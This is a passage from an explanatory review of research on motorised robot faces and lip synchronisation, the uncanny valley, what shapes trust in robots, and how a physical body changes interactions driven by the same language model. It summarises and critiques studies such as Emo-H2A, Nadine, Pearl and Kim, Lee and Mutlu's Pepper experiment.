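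According to the paper, the robot accurately closes its lips in words such as "blue". But Hod Lipson, the lab's director, said in the university's announcement that the team had particular difficulty with hard sounds such as "B" and puckered ones such as "W". Timing is another weakness. People begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound, and the researchers think training on closely aligned sound, video and motor data would help the robot do the same.

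### How well the learned lips performed

Hu and colleagues filmed the robot speaking three sentences and measured the error as the distance between the 16-number codes for this footage and those for the synthetic video. On the first sentence, the error was 0.014 for the learned method, 0.63 for a jaw driven by loudness and 0.54 for commands picked at random from the robot's recorded movements. Shifting the learned movements by half a second raised the error to 0.36, and shifting them by only 0.033 seconds raised it to 0.049. One passage of the paper gives the smaller shift as 0.33 seconds, but the description of the test and the table of results both give 0.033.

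These errors measure distance from a synthetic video, not how people react. They also favour the learned method, because it chose its movements using the same 16-number code. The same limits apply to the test of other languages, in which the error for ten languages not used in training stayed within the range for English. That test used one sentence per language, and no native speakers judged whether the lips looked right.

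In a survey, 1,300 online workers each judged the robot's lip movements in one of 13 short clips. They saw a synthetic target video above three films of the robot and chose the film that best matched it. Workers chose the learned method 812 times, or 62.5% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. They chose the loudness-driven jaw 301 times and landmark matching, which selects the recorded frame with the most similar lip outline, 187 times.

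Of the two weaker methods, landmark matching had a lower error than the loudness-driven jaw, but fewer people chose it in the survey. In *ROSE*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on their own 34-motor head after retraining Hu and colleagues' method on it.

| Method | Error (Hu and colleagues, sentence 1) | Share of choices (Hu and colleagues) | Error (Fu and colleagues, clip 1) | Lip-sync rating, 1 to 5 (Fu and colleagues) |
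|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' learned method | 0.014 | 62.5% | 0.020 | 3.40 |
| Landmark matching | 0.40 | 14.4% | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| Random commands | 0.54 | not included | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| Jaw driven by loudness | 0.63 | 23.2% | 0.69 | 1.69 |

The methods ranked in the same order by error on both robots, but Fu and colleagues' raters preferred landmark matching to the loudness-driven jaw. They also preferred that jaw to random movement, although the jaw's error was higher. The error measure is therefore a poor guide to small differences in how good the lips look. It is safer to conclude that the learned method is far better than the simple ones, because both studies found this, although Fu and colleagues do not say how many raters they used.

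Hu and colleagues' survey did not test carefully handmade rules like those of Li and colleagues, so it doesn't show that learning works better than the best handmade method. Participants compared silicone lips with an animation and never talked to the robot. Only two of the 1,300 participants were over 60, although the researchers suggest elder care as one use for such faces. They also suggest that people may lose trust in a robot with badly synchronised lips, but the survey did not measure trust.

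### Newer ways to drive a motorised face

Fu and colleagues also tested a method that skips the synthetic video. One network turns sound or text into a compact description of facial movement, and a second turns that description into motor commands. This raised the speed from 15 to 60 frames per second. On the first test clip, the error fell from 0.020 with Hu and colleagues' method to 0.016, and the average lip-sync rating over all the clips rose from 3.40 to 3.78.

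In *SingingBot*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the video step and made it more elaborate. To make a robot sing, they generated a realistic video of a person singing the song and measured 52 facial features in each frame, such as how far the jaw was open. They then converted these measurements into motor commands using hand-written rules. Forty people gave the result 3.57 out of 5 for lip synchronisation, compared with 2.21 for an earlier method that learned the conversion.

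The improvement probably comes from the realistic video rather than the hand-made rules. The earlier method used a simpler facial animation, and when Xu and colleagues applied their rules to that same animation, the results scored worse than the earlier method on an automatic test of lip synchronisation. Neither new system looks very lifelike yet. Average realism ratings were 3.02 out of 5 for SingingBot and 3.41 for Fu and colleagues' robot.

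### What lip movement leaves out

People can still see a robot's face while it listens, and the robot can move its eyes, brows and neck as well as its mouth. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026). Their robot heads, which have 21 motors in the face and three in the neck, performed four dialogues based on films and a Chinese folk tale. The 100 raters watched each original scene and then five robot versions of it in random order.

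| Version | Average score out of 10, across the four scenes |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.9 to 8.3 |
| No reactions while listening | 6.4 to 7.2 |
| Random neck movement | 6.2 to 6.8 |
| No neck movement | 6.1 to 6.6 |
| Speaker moves only the mouth | 5.5 to 6.1 |

The version with only mouth movement did worst in the study, even though its lips still followed the speech. Switching off the listener's reactions also lowered the scores, and random neck movement was hardly better than none, so the head has to move at the right times. But the raters judged how well the robots performed a scene they had just watched, so the scores favored good acting. Of the 100 raters, 95 had a background in robotics, computer vision, film or interface design. Other people might care less whether the neck moves, especially when they want an answer to a question.

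The full system makes the robot react as a listener by switching between two sources of sound:

input to the face = g × robot's own voice + (1 − g) × other person's voice

g is near 1 while the robot talks and near 0 while it listens. The face can therefore react while the other person is still speaking, before a finished transcript can be sent to a language model. These reactions are not evidence that the language model has understood anything, since a robot can nod at the right moment during a sentence that its speech recogniser gets wrong.

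People also seem to prefer a robot that gestures as it speaks. Jiang and colleagues had 20 people rank five versions of each of 12 replies from the G1 humanoid, with 5 as the best rank. For naturalness, the voice alone averaged 1.1 and the voice with a moving face averaged 2.1. The three versions that added arm gestures averaged between 3.1 and 4.8, and the highest-ranked one chose gestures to fit the meaning of the reply. In 240 choices of an overall favourite, people picked the version with a face but no gestures only once. Ranks give only the order of the versions, so they don't measure how much the face added.

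### Expression from inside the language model

Lip movements can follow the sound of the voice, but a smile or a frown should fit the meaning of the words. The usual method is to wait for the language model to finish its reply, use a model to label the reply's emotion, and play a preset expression. This is slow, and a single label doesn't suit a reply that opens with sympathy and ends with encouragement.

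*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the robot's facial expression from the language model's internal calculations. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to choose that token. The researchers looked for the part of this list that varies with emotional tone.

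They started with a dictionary of English words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). The model has its own list of numbers for each word, which it uses when choosing what to write. For valence, the researchers averaged the lists for 50 very pleasant words, did the same for 50 very unpleasant ones and subtracted one average from the other:

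valence direction = average of pleasant words − average of unpleasant words

They then scaled the result to a length of 1. At each token, the software measures how far the hidden state, also scaled to a length of 1, points in this direction:

valence = s × (valence direction · hidden state) + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, while s and b rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1. Arousal is scored the same way. The two scores determine a mixture of seven preset expressions, such as happiness and fear, and the mixture sets the positions of the robot's 29 motors. None of this requires further training of the language model.

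The scores depend on context as well as individual words. In 200 test cases, the researchers placed the same positive remark after a good situation and after a bad one that made it sarcastic. Valence was 0.19 lower on average when the remark was sarcastic. The scores describe the tone of the text and are not evidence that the model feels anything. They don't measure accuracy, so the robot could look cheerful while giving a wrong answer.

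The face first moved after 0.96 seconds, while methods that waited for the whole reply took at least 9.9 seconds on the same computer. That computer had no graphics processor, so a faster one would narrow the gap. When the system commanded a more positive or negative expression partway through a reply, the face moved in the matching direction 87.5% of the time, compared with 37% to 49% for the other methods. But the researchers scored every method against their own system's commands, which the label-based methods never received, so those methods' low scores don't show that their expressions were unsuitable.

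A test with 20 people is better evidence. They read sentences that contained a change of emotion and watched silent videos of the robot's face. In 83.5% of trials they chose the face driven by the hidden states as the best match for the change, compared with 11.5% for the same movements in shuffled order and 5% for a fixed expression. Robots that use a commercial language model over the internet usually cannot use this method, because the provider sends back the reply without the hidden states.

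The videos were silent because the robot cannot yet synchronise its lips while it shows these expressions. Speech and emotional expressions use the same motors. A smile pulls the corners of the mouth outwards, while "oo" brings them together, and a surprised face drops the jaw, while "b" requires closed lips. If the software adds the two sets of commands together, the mouth may form neither a proper smile nor a proper "oo", and parts of the mechanism can work against each other. An animated mouth avoids the mechanical problem, and *eBear* blended visemes with expressions on its screen in 2015. For motorised faces, Liu and colleagues propose a separate lip controller that runs on the same clock as the voice, but they have not built it yet.

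## What a humanlike, moving face does to liking and trust

Convincing lip movement doesn't necessarily make people like or trust a robot more. Engineers who build humanlike faces usually hope that people will accept a more humanlike robot more readily. But the uncanny valley hypothesis, proposed in 1970, gave roboticists reason to fear that such a robot could put people off.

### The uncanny valley

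The fear comes from an essay by Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist. Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and liking gives way to unease. Liking recovers only when a robot is indistinguishable from a person. The "uncanny valley" is the sudden dip in a graph of liking against human likeness. Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, point out that Mori drew the curve from personal experience and conjecture, not from data.

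In Mori's examples, industrial robots leave people indifferent, toy robots appeal to them, and a prosthetic hand that looks nearly real disturbs them. He expected movement to strengthen every reaction, making the toy robot more appealing and the hand more disturbing. If he was right, moving lips would make a simple robot more likeable but an almost human one less so.

Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, explain why Mori's essay is hard to test as written. Mori also placed corpses and zombies in the valley, but they horrify people mostly for reasons other than human likeness. His word for the vertical axis, *shinwakan*, has no exact English equivalent. Translators have tried "familiarity", "likability" and "affinity", so researchers testing the same curve have often measured different reactions.

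### Why an almost human face might seem eerie

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different advice for designers. One is that a robot seems eerie when its features don't match, such as artificial eyes in realistic skin, but not when its whole face is artificial. Research cited in *Do Not Freak Me Out!* (2024) found that a human face with a synthetic voice, or a robot with a human voice, seemed eerier than a face and voice that matched. If this explanation is right, clumsy lip movement should do more harm on a realistic face than on a cartoon one.

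Another explanation is that people can't decide whether they are looking at a person or a machine. If so, a designer could avoid the problem by making it obvious that the robot is a robot.

The explanation most relevant to language models is that a very humanlike appearance can make people expect humanlike behaviour, which the robot then doesn't show (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025, *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*). A designer could make the robot look simpler or try to make its behaviour match its appearance, for example by improving its conversation.

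Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for mismatched features as an explanation in the experiments they reviewed. They found no consistent evidence that every way of making a figure more human eventually produces a dip in liking, or that movement deepens the dip. They could not judge the unclear-category explanation because too few studies had tested it. *Understanding the Uncanny* describes a later experiment in which 72 people viewed pictures of 60 robots and humans. Their reactions showed a clear valley, and both unusual features and an unclear category provoked aversion. The valley may therefore have more than one cause. However, people's reactions to a picture may not last through a conversation.

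The evidence on real robots includes too few very humanlike ones to confirm or refute the uncanny valley. A meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by Mara and colleagues covered 131 evaluations of robots by 3,556 people. All 49 studies used the same questionnaire, usually with five-point scales for human likeness and likability. Liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the scale. It did not fall, but hardly any robot had an average human-likeness score above 3.5, roughly where Mori expected liking to start falling. A third of the ratings were of NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a robot. *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* describes the valley's boundary as unclear and likely to vary with conditions.

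Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between groups of participants. Moving robots scored 0.35 points higher than static ones for human likeness, but no higher for likability. Robots that talked or made sounds were 0.27 points more likable than mute ones. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of adding movement to a particular face, because they mostly compare different robots in different studies and only 19 of the results came from static robots.

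### A mouth that moves

*Evaluation of artificial mouths in social robots* (Castro-González, Alcocer-Luna and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of a robot that differed only in the mouth. The robot, MBot, was built to talk and play with children in a hospital's cancer ward, and had a panel of 283 red lights where a mouth would be. Seventy-nine adults each watched a six-minute video of MBot telling its story from a script, with one of four mouth designs: no mouth, a static smile, a wavy line that moved with the voice, or a pair of lips that opened and closed with the voice.

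Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 7 on adjectives such as "lively", "friendly" and "sad". The only significant differences were between the smile and no mouth. The median rating for "happy" was 5 with the smile and 3 without a mouth (p = 0.044), and for "sad" it was 1 with the smile and 2.5 without a mouth (p = 0.021). These results are fragile, because the researchers corrected for the number of mouths they compared but not for the dozen adjectives. The moving humanlike mouth did not differ significantly from any other version on any adjective.

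The researchers had also expected the humanlike mouth to hold people's attention, so they asked them ten questions about what the robot had said. The median number of correct answers was 7.5 with the humanlike mouth, 7 with the smile or the wave and 5.5 with no mouth. The average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), but with about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

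Preferences were clearer when everyone watched all four versions side by side. People tended to pick the humanlike mouth as the liveliest and the one they liked most. They usually picked the wave or the missing mouth as the most dangerous, partly depending on what they had seen before. Those who had spent six minutes with the mouthless robot tended to choose the wave, and those who had watched the wave tended to choose the mouthless robot. A side-by-side comparison draws attention to a feature that people may hardly notice when they meet one robot. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of robot heads, because raters also watched several versions of each scene.

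The experiment can't isolate the effect of movement, because the humanlike mouth moved and had a neutral expression, while the smile was cheerful and didn't move. Nobody saw the humanlike mouth held still. The researchers did not measure trust.

*Do Not Freak Me Out!* describes a more direct test of lip movement, using an animated adviser on a screen instead of a robot. Users of the researchers' earlier advisers had complained that the moving lips were creepy, so the researchers made four versions of an adviser called Erica. She looked either realistic or like a cartoon, and her lips either moved or stayed still as she spoke. Erica taught first-year psychology students ways to manage emotions in a scripted conversation of about ten minutes. The students chose their replies from a list and could read Erica's words on the screen.

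The analysis covered the 150 of 220 students who finished the conversation and passed an attention check. Their eeriness ratings were neutral on average and did not differ detectably between the versions. Erica scored higher with still lips on eight other ratings, by 0.50 to 0.87 points on seven-point scales, with the largest difference in sociability. The cartoon scored higher than the realistic version on only two ratings, usability and the students' attitude to the conversation.

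Students even rated Erica's appearance as more human (by 0.77 points) and more natural (by 0.66) when the lips didn't move. Poor animation could explain this, but the researchers did not vary or measure how accurately the lips followed the speech. The result is a good reason to switch off bad lip movement, but it doesn't predict how people would react to better lip movement or to a physical mouth. The margins of error for several of the eight differences also came close to zero, and the analysis did not include about 70 of the students who had been assigned to a version.

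Neither the lips nor the style of the face affected what the students learned. Scores on four multiple-choice questions did not improve noticeably in any group. Yet the students became more confident in their answers and in their ability to recommend the methods to other people, whichever Erica they had talked to. Confidence that grows without knowledge is a risk with any adviser, and keeping the lips still did not prevent it in this experiment. However, four questions are a crude test, and about 40% of the students had studied the topic before. Because every group had an adviser, the study also can't show that Erica caused the extra confidence.

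### The eyes of a physical robot

Barrow and Moore did measure trust in their Furhat experiment, which tested whether a robot benefits from a "babyface". Psychologists have found that people tend to trust adults with childlike features, such as large eyes and thin eyebrows. The experiment's eight faces therefore combined eyes that were large or small and round or narrow with thick or thin eyebrows.

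Round eyes increased trust on both of the study's measures (p = 0.001 for each), raising the average rating from about 3.75 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. Eye size had no significant overall effect on the ratings (p = 0.79), and the advantage of thin eyebrows fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The most trusted face had small, round eyes and thin eyebrows (4.55), while the least trusted had small, narrow eyes and thick eyebrows (3.33).

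The results therefore only partly supported the babyface idea. In interviews, participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", and the researchers suspect they made the eyes too big for the face. This fits the mismatched-features explanation, because large eyes may be appealing in general but look wrong on a particular robot. Eye shapes also vary between populations, so people elsewhere might react differently.

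The experiment included no conversation, so it measured only first impressions. People form these impressions of human faces in less than a tenth of a second, whether or not the impressions are accurate. Rounder eyes don't improve a robot's advice, so if they make people follow all of it more readily, they increase reliance without making trust better calibrated.

### Good conversation on a very humanlike robot

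Nadine is far more realistic than MBot or NAO. It looks like a woman and has motors that move its face and upper body. For *Mitigating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Hyper-Realistic Robots* (2025), Kang, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues placed it in a university lobby in Geneva and connected it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Students rated the robot by its appearance, talked to it about anything they liked for an average of six minutes, and then rated it again.

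| Average rating | Before | After | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.90 | 3.71 | 0.83 |
| Approachable | 3.22 | 3.85 | 0.55 |
| Creepy | 3.46 | 2.91 | −0.39 |

The effect size d measures a change relative to how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The students found Nadine much more pleasant after the conversation, but only somewhat less creepy. Their creepiness ratings also varied more afterward (a standard deviation of 1.21, up from 0.95), so the conversation seems to have reassured some students much more than others.

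Kang and colleagues conclude that a language model's conversational skill can reduce the uncanny valley effect. Their experiment can't establish this, because every student talked to the same robot, Nadine, and there was no comparison group. The students might have found Nadine less creepy after six minutes even if it had said very little, because they had got used to it. They may also have given generous second ratings because they had just enjoyed something new. The researchers switched off Nadine's emotional system and long-term memory to isolate the effect of conversation, but this doesn't separate conversation from familiarity. An obvious comparison would have been a group that talked to Nadine running its earlier rule-based chatbot. If those students had found Nadine just as creepy after six minutes as before, the case for the language model would be much stronger.

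In a further analysis, students were more willing to continue talking if they found the conversation interesting (b = 0.60, p < 0.001) or natural (b = 0.31, p = 0.015). Finding it humanlike made no significant difference after accounting for the other two ratings (p = 0.095). These results are useful for designing conversations, but they don't explain why Nadine came to seem less creepy, because the analysis predicted only willingness to continue.

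The paper also gives the number of participants as 80, 58 and 68 in different places. The statistics fit 68. The safest reading is that a short conversation with Nadine did not make most students more uncomfortable, and that many found the robot more pleasant than it looked. The students did not rate their trust in the robot or receive advice that tested that trust.

### Faces that are not human

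A designer can also avoid the valley by not imitating a person. Yip and Macdonald (2026), in *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, tried this with Qoobo, a soft robot cushion with a swinging tail and no face. Twenty-four volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that showed a virtual face on the cushion. Yip and Macdonald combined five kinds of face (animal, robot, emoji, anime and eyes alone) with five kinds of sound (cat noises, human vocal sounds, electronic noises, music and the nonsense speech of the video game Animal Crossing). The volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed an emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how appropriate they seemed.

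According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), animal faces and sounds did well on a robot with an animal-like body, and anime faces ranked just as highly. Yip suggests that anime faces can be more expressive than a real animal's face without seeming uncanny. Faces conveyed emotion and created a sense of connection better than sounds did. An earlier study in virtual reality, *Evaluating Transferable Emotion Expressions for Zoomorphic Robots using VR Prototyping* (2024), also found facial expressions important for animal-like robots.

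The volunteers found human sounds easier to interpret than animal sounds but liked them less, as the mismatch explanation would predict for a human voice coming from a furry cushion. They also said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important, yet a design's readability had little influence on whether they preferred it. What people say they want from a robot's face may therefore be a poor guide to what they will like.

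The study offers good reasons to give an animal-like robot an animal or anime face. It doesn't show that such faces are better than human ones, because no version had a realistic human face. The robot also didn't hold a conversation or give advice, so the rankings don't show whether a cartoon face that suits a companion would seem out of place on a robot that reminds people to take their medicine.

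### What people already believe about the robot

What people have heard about a robot can change the expression they see on its face. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people photographs of 36 robots with roughly neutral expressions, each with an invented story about 18 seconds long. For example, one robot taught social skills to people with autism, another assembled orders in a warehouse, and another reported children to the secret police. The researchers varied which robot had which kind of story, so differences between the faces could not explain the results.

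Before the stories, participants rated the expressions of the three groups of robots about the same. Afterwards, on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive, they rated the expressions of robots with a negative story 1.14 points lower than those of robots with a neutral story. A positive story raised the rating by only 0.17 points. The stories changed trust much more. Compared with a neutral story, a negative one lowered trustworthiness ratings by 3.42 points and a positive one raised them by 0.37.

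By comparison, round eyes added about 0.56 points in Barrow and Moore's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and one showed photographs instead of a physical robot. Still, a short account of bad conduct appears to matter far more than a favourable eye shape. It is also a better reason for distrust, because someone who believes a robot informs on children is right not to trust it. Surprisingly, people saw the bad conduct in the robot's face, even though the face had not changed.

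Participants might have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. To check this, Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 new participants and 18 of the robots, using electrodes to record the participants' brain activity. Negative stories strengthened a brain response associated with early face perception, which occurs about 130 to 180 milliseconds after a face appears. That is probably too early to reflect a deliberate effort to please the researchers. The stories had no detectable effect on a slightly later response, which reflects a fast emotional reaction and usually changes when people learn something bad about a human. Participants seem to have seen the robots as hostile without reacting as emotionally as they would to a hostile person.

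Positive stories had no significant effect on brain responses, and their effect on expression ratings in the second experiment was too small to be clear. The researchers excluded five people who strongly doubted the stories, so the findings apply to people who believe such stories. A care home may gain less from introducing a robot as a helpful companion than it would lose from a rumour that the robot records private conversations.

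### Liking, first impressions and lasting trust

The experiments on robot faces differ in what people saw and what the researchers measured, and only one of them used a language model.

| Study | What people saw | Source of the words | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro-González and colleagues | video of a robot, with still, moving or no mouth | script | impressions, attention |
| *Do Not Freak Me Out!* | adviser on a screen, with still or moving lips | script | eeriness, experience, learning, confidence |
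| Barrow and Moore | physical robot head with a projected face | no conversation | trust ratings, tokens risked |
| Kang and colleagues | physical robot with a motorised face | language model | pleasantness, creepiness, approachability |
| Yip and Macdonald | physical robot with a virtual face | no conversation | clarity of emotion, empathy, fit |
| Maier and colleagues | photographs of robots | no conversation | perceived expression, trust ratings, brain activity |

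The evidence is strongest for effects on liking. People tend to like moderately humanlike robots more than purely mechanical ones, and features that fit together matter more than realism. People can find a moving mouth more attractive than a still one when they compare the two directly, but bad lip movement can be worse than none. None of these experiments compared good and bad lip movement on the same physical robot during a conversation.

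The shape of a robot's eyes or a story about the robot can easily change how much people trust it at first. The effect of uncanniness on trust is less certain. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that examined both uncanniness and trust or a related measure, such as credibility or willingness to use the agent. Many found that uncanniness reduced trust, but others found no effect. In 42 of the studies, people only judged pictures, recordings or transcripts, and seven used a physical robot. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire.

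Here too, what people report can differ from what they do. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human. However, whether they used its advice depended on how good the advice was, not on how the adviser looked. Eeriness doesn't always make an adviser less persuasive. *Do Not Freak Me Out!* describes an experiment by Abdulrahman and Richards in which people found an adviser eerier with a synthetic voice than with a human one, yet the synthetic voice left them with a stronger intention to change their behaviour. An eerie face therefore won't reliably prevent over-reliance.

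Lasting trust develops as people see how often a robot is right and how it behaves after a mistake. None of the six experiments in the table followed people after the study ended, and the conversations with Nadine and Erica lasted only minutes. A face that makes people trust a robot at first may stop mattering once they know how good its advice is, or it may make them slower to notice errors. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same robot and language model for several weeks, with the robot's mouth moving for half of them and still for the rest, and record how often each group followed correct and incorrect advice.

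## What a physical body adds to the same language model

A robot in the room adds a voice, a visible figure and physical presence to a text chat. Researchers who compare a text chatbot with a talking robot change all three at once, so they can't tell which one made the difference.

### From text to voice

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an online experiment on adding speech to written answers. Its 2,165 American participants each asked what looked like a language model 20 fixed questions about medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same prepared answers. About half only read them, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

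People who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate (p < 0.001 for both), so the voice seems to have made the same sentences sound more correct. However, they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

The effect on accuracy ratings was small, less than a third of the difference between answers about careers, which were rated most accurate, and answers about medicines, which were rated least accurate. The p-value also looks too low. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is about 0.004 for the voice effect on accuracy, but 0.03 and 0.04 in the analyses of risk and checking, which used the same people and design. With a standard error of 0.03, the effect on accuracy (0.10) would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller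 margin.

The researchers also varied whether answers began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording made no overall difference, but people rated answers about medicines as more accurate and less risky to rely on when the wording used "I". The effect was reversed for answers about careers.

Participants asked their questions by clicking a button, so the system could not mishear them, and the text stayed on the screen while the voice read it aloud. People who talk to a robot often have neither advantage. The researchers did not vary whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether a voice makes people believe more errors.

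### From a voice to a figure on a screen

Adding a visible figure has had mixed results. *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) cites an experiment by Berry and colleagues with an animated adviser called GRETA. People found GRETA more likeable and helpful than the same adviser presented only through voice or text, but they remembered the advice least well when GRETA gave it, possibly because the animation distracted them.

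*AI Apology* (2024), a review of machines that apologise for their mistakes, describes an experiment in which Pei and colleagues compared a physical robot, a virtual robot and a map. People trusted both robots more than the map and showed less physiological stress with them. Pei and colleagues reported no direct difference between the two robots, so a figure on a screen may have been enough for the benefit.

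Haresamudram and colleagues also compared a smart speaker with a humanoid robot and found no significant effect of body or voice on trust. Their 785 participants only watched a three-minute video of the agent planning a holiday as a travel assistant, so neither device was physically present. With almost 400 people for each body, the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small difference.

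People rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot. The researchers suggest that people expected more of the robot than of the speaker because of its shape, and that the robot fell short. Otto also completed the task in every video, and trust was high throughout. If people judge an assistant mainly by whether it does the job, its body may matter more when the assistant fails. The researchers mention an experiment in a workplace setting, by Robb and colleagues, in which trust did differ between a Furhat robot and a smart speaker.

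### From the screen to the room

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with screen characters, all done long before robots ran on language models. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on video or animated characters, and people viewed them more positively. People responded in much the same way to robots and animated characters when both appeared on a screen. Li concluded that the robot's presence in the room matters, rather than the fact that it has a physical body. This fits Haresamudram and colleagues' result.

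*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 experiments that compared a physical robot with a virtual or less embodied agent. In 41 (63.1%), all the results favoured the physical robot, and in another ten they were mixed but mostly favourable. Ten experiments found no difference, and four were mostly or entirely unfavourable. The review calls this strong support for physical robots.

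The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it gives a barely detectable benefit the same weight as a large one and will be too favourable if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Twenty-four of the experiments had fewer than 30 participants. Benefits were slightly more common in people's perceptions of the robot (43 of 57 experiments) than in their task performance (37 of 52). The review gives the second total as 57, but its breakdown and percentage fit 52.

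Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) tested obedience as well as opinion in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*. A humanoid robot asked people to move books, either in person or over live video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both versions, but they complied more often with odd requests, such as throwing books in the bin, when it was in the room.

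The researchers interpreted this as a sign of trust, but people could equally have complied out of politeness or because they guessed that the experimenters wanted the books thrown away. Whatever the reason, a robot's presence can make people more willing to carry out a request they would normally question, which is worrying if the robot makes mistakes.

A robot's physical presence may also help when a person supplies the words. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports field trials of a remotely operated android in which many participants rated the experience favourably compared with video calls. These trials can't show what the android would add to a language model.

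### A robot that people liked more and told less

Powers and colleagues separated the effect of physical presence from that of the robot itself by comparing four versions of the same health interviewer. Pearl, a nursing robot, had an animated face whose lips moved in time with its scripted speech. Participants met Pearl in the room, saw it life-size on live video, or interacted with a computer-drawn version on a monitor or a large screen. The 113 participants typed their answers, so speech recognition could not affect the results.

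| Average | Drawn agent, monitor | Drawn agent, large screen | Robot on video | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness rating | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
| Lifelikeness rating (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Length of conversation (minutes) | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Words about own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |

People rated the two robots more highly than the drawn agents across all the traits, including trustworthiness and competence, and rated the robot in the room more highly than the one on video. They also found conversation with the robot in the room the most helpful and enjoyable. Yet they told both robots less about themselves than they told the drawn agents. The sensitive questions, which were not strictly medical, included whether the person had ever deliberately hurt someone's feelings. People were not significantly less likely to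 admit such things to a robot, but they said less about them.

The researchers had expected this because people often worry about how others will judge them, and they reveal more to a computer than in a face-to-face interview. In *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, a summary of a later paper on the experiment, Wright (2021) adds that people saw the drawn agent more as an administrative process that simply needed their information. A clinic that wants frank answers may therefore do better with an on-screen agent, even if patients say they prefer the robot.

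The result doesn't entirely fit Li's conclusion about presence. People disclosed about as little to the robot on video as to the robot in the room, so being in the same room can't explain why they held back. Something about the robot itself, even on video, seems to have made people disclose less than they did to a drawing of it.

People also remembered less of what the physical robot told them. Pearl had listed ways to keep the mind active, such as puzzles and reading. When asked afterwards to name them, people recalled an average of 2.5 after talking to a drawn agent, 2.0 after the robot on video and 1.4 after the robot in the room. Scores on multiple-choice questions did not differ between the groups. Some participants, especially those who met the robot in person, were not fluent in English and had trouble with its synthetic voice. The researchers adjusted for how well people said they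 had understood the robot, but this may not have fully corrected for the language difficulties.

People rated the advice as more useful when the robot was in the room, but they remembered less of it and did not clearly follow it more. They were not significantly more likely to say they would exercise, floss or eat salad, and those offered snack bars afterwards ate as many calories whichever version they had met.

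### Text, voice and robot with one language model

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) compared a text chat, a voice and a Pepper robot, all using the same version of GPT-3.5. For the voice version, they hid Pepper behind a black screen so that the voice and microphones were the same as in the robot version. They did not include an animated figure.

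Thirty-two people, with an average age of 27, each did one type of task with all three agents, in varying order, so each task had about eight participants.

| Task | What people did | Preferences in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | made a café drink by following instructions | six preferred the robot |
| Negotiate | haggled over second-hand goods | four found the robot best for building rapport |
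| Choose | picked items to pack for a trip | five found text the most effective |
| Generate | took turns adding sentences to a story | seven found typing easier than talking |

The robot had no clear advantage in the questionnaires. People did not rate Pepper as significantly more humanlike, lifelike, likeable or intelligent than the text chat. They were more satisfied with text than with the voice, and marginally more satisfied with text than with the robot. The researchers relied on the interviews to conclude that the robot did well at building connection and at deliberation, meaning the back-and-forth of the negotiation.

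The clearest measured benefit of the body was fewer failures, such as interruptions, misheard words and nonsensical answers. The researchers counted the most failures with the hidden voice, fewer with the visible robot and the fewest with the text chat. The voice and the robot used the same equipment, so the difference between them probably came from what people could see. Pepper lowered its arms, tilted its head and shifted its gaze when it finished speaking, which helped people judge when to talk. A light on a smart speaker might do the same much more cheaply.

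The voice and the robot had another advantage over text for making drinks, because people could ask questions while their hands were busy. Some also felt the robot was keeping them company, and one wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me".

The negotiation is more troubling because the researchers had told the model to sell each item for as much as it could. Five people said that seeing the robot and interacting with it physically made it seem more reliable than the voice or the text chat. A buyer who feels rapport with the robot may be easier to overcharge, but the researchers did not report whether people agreed to pay it more.

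### Errors, expectations and pressure

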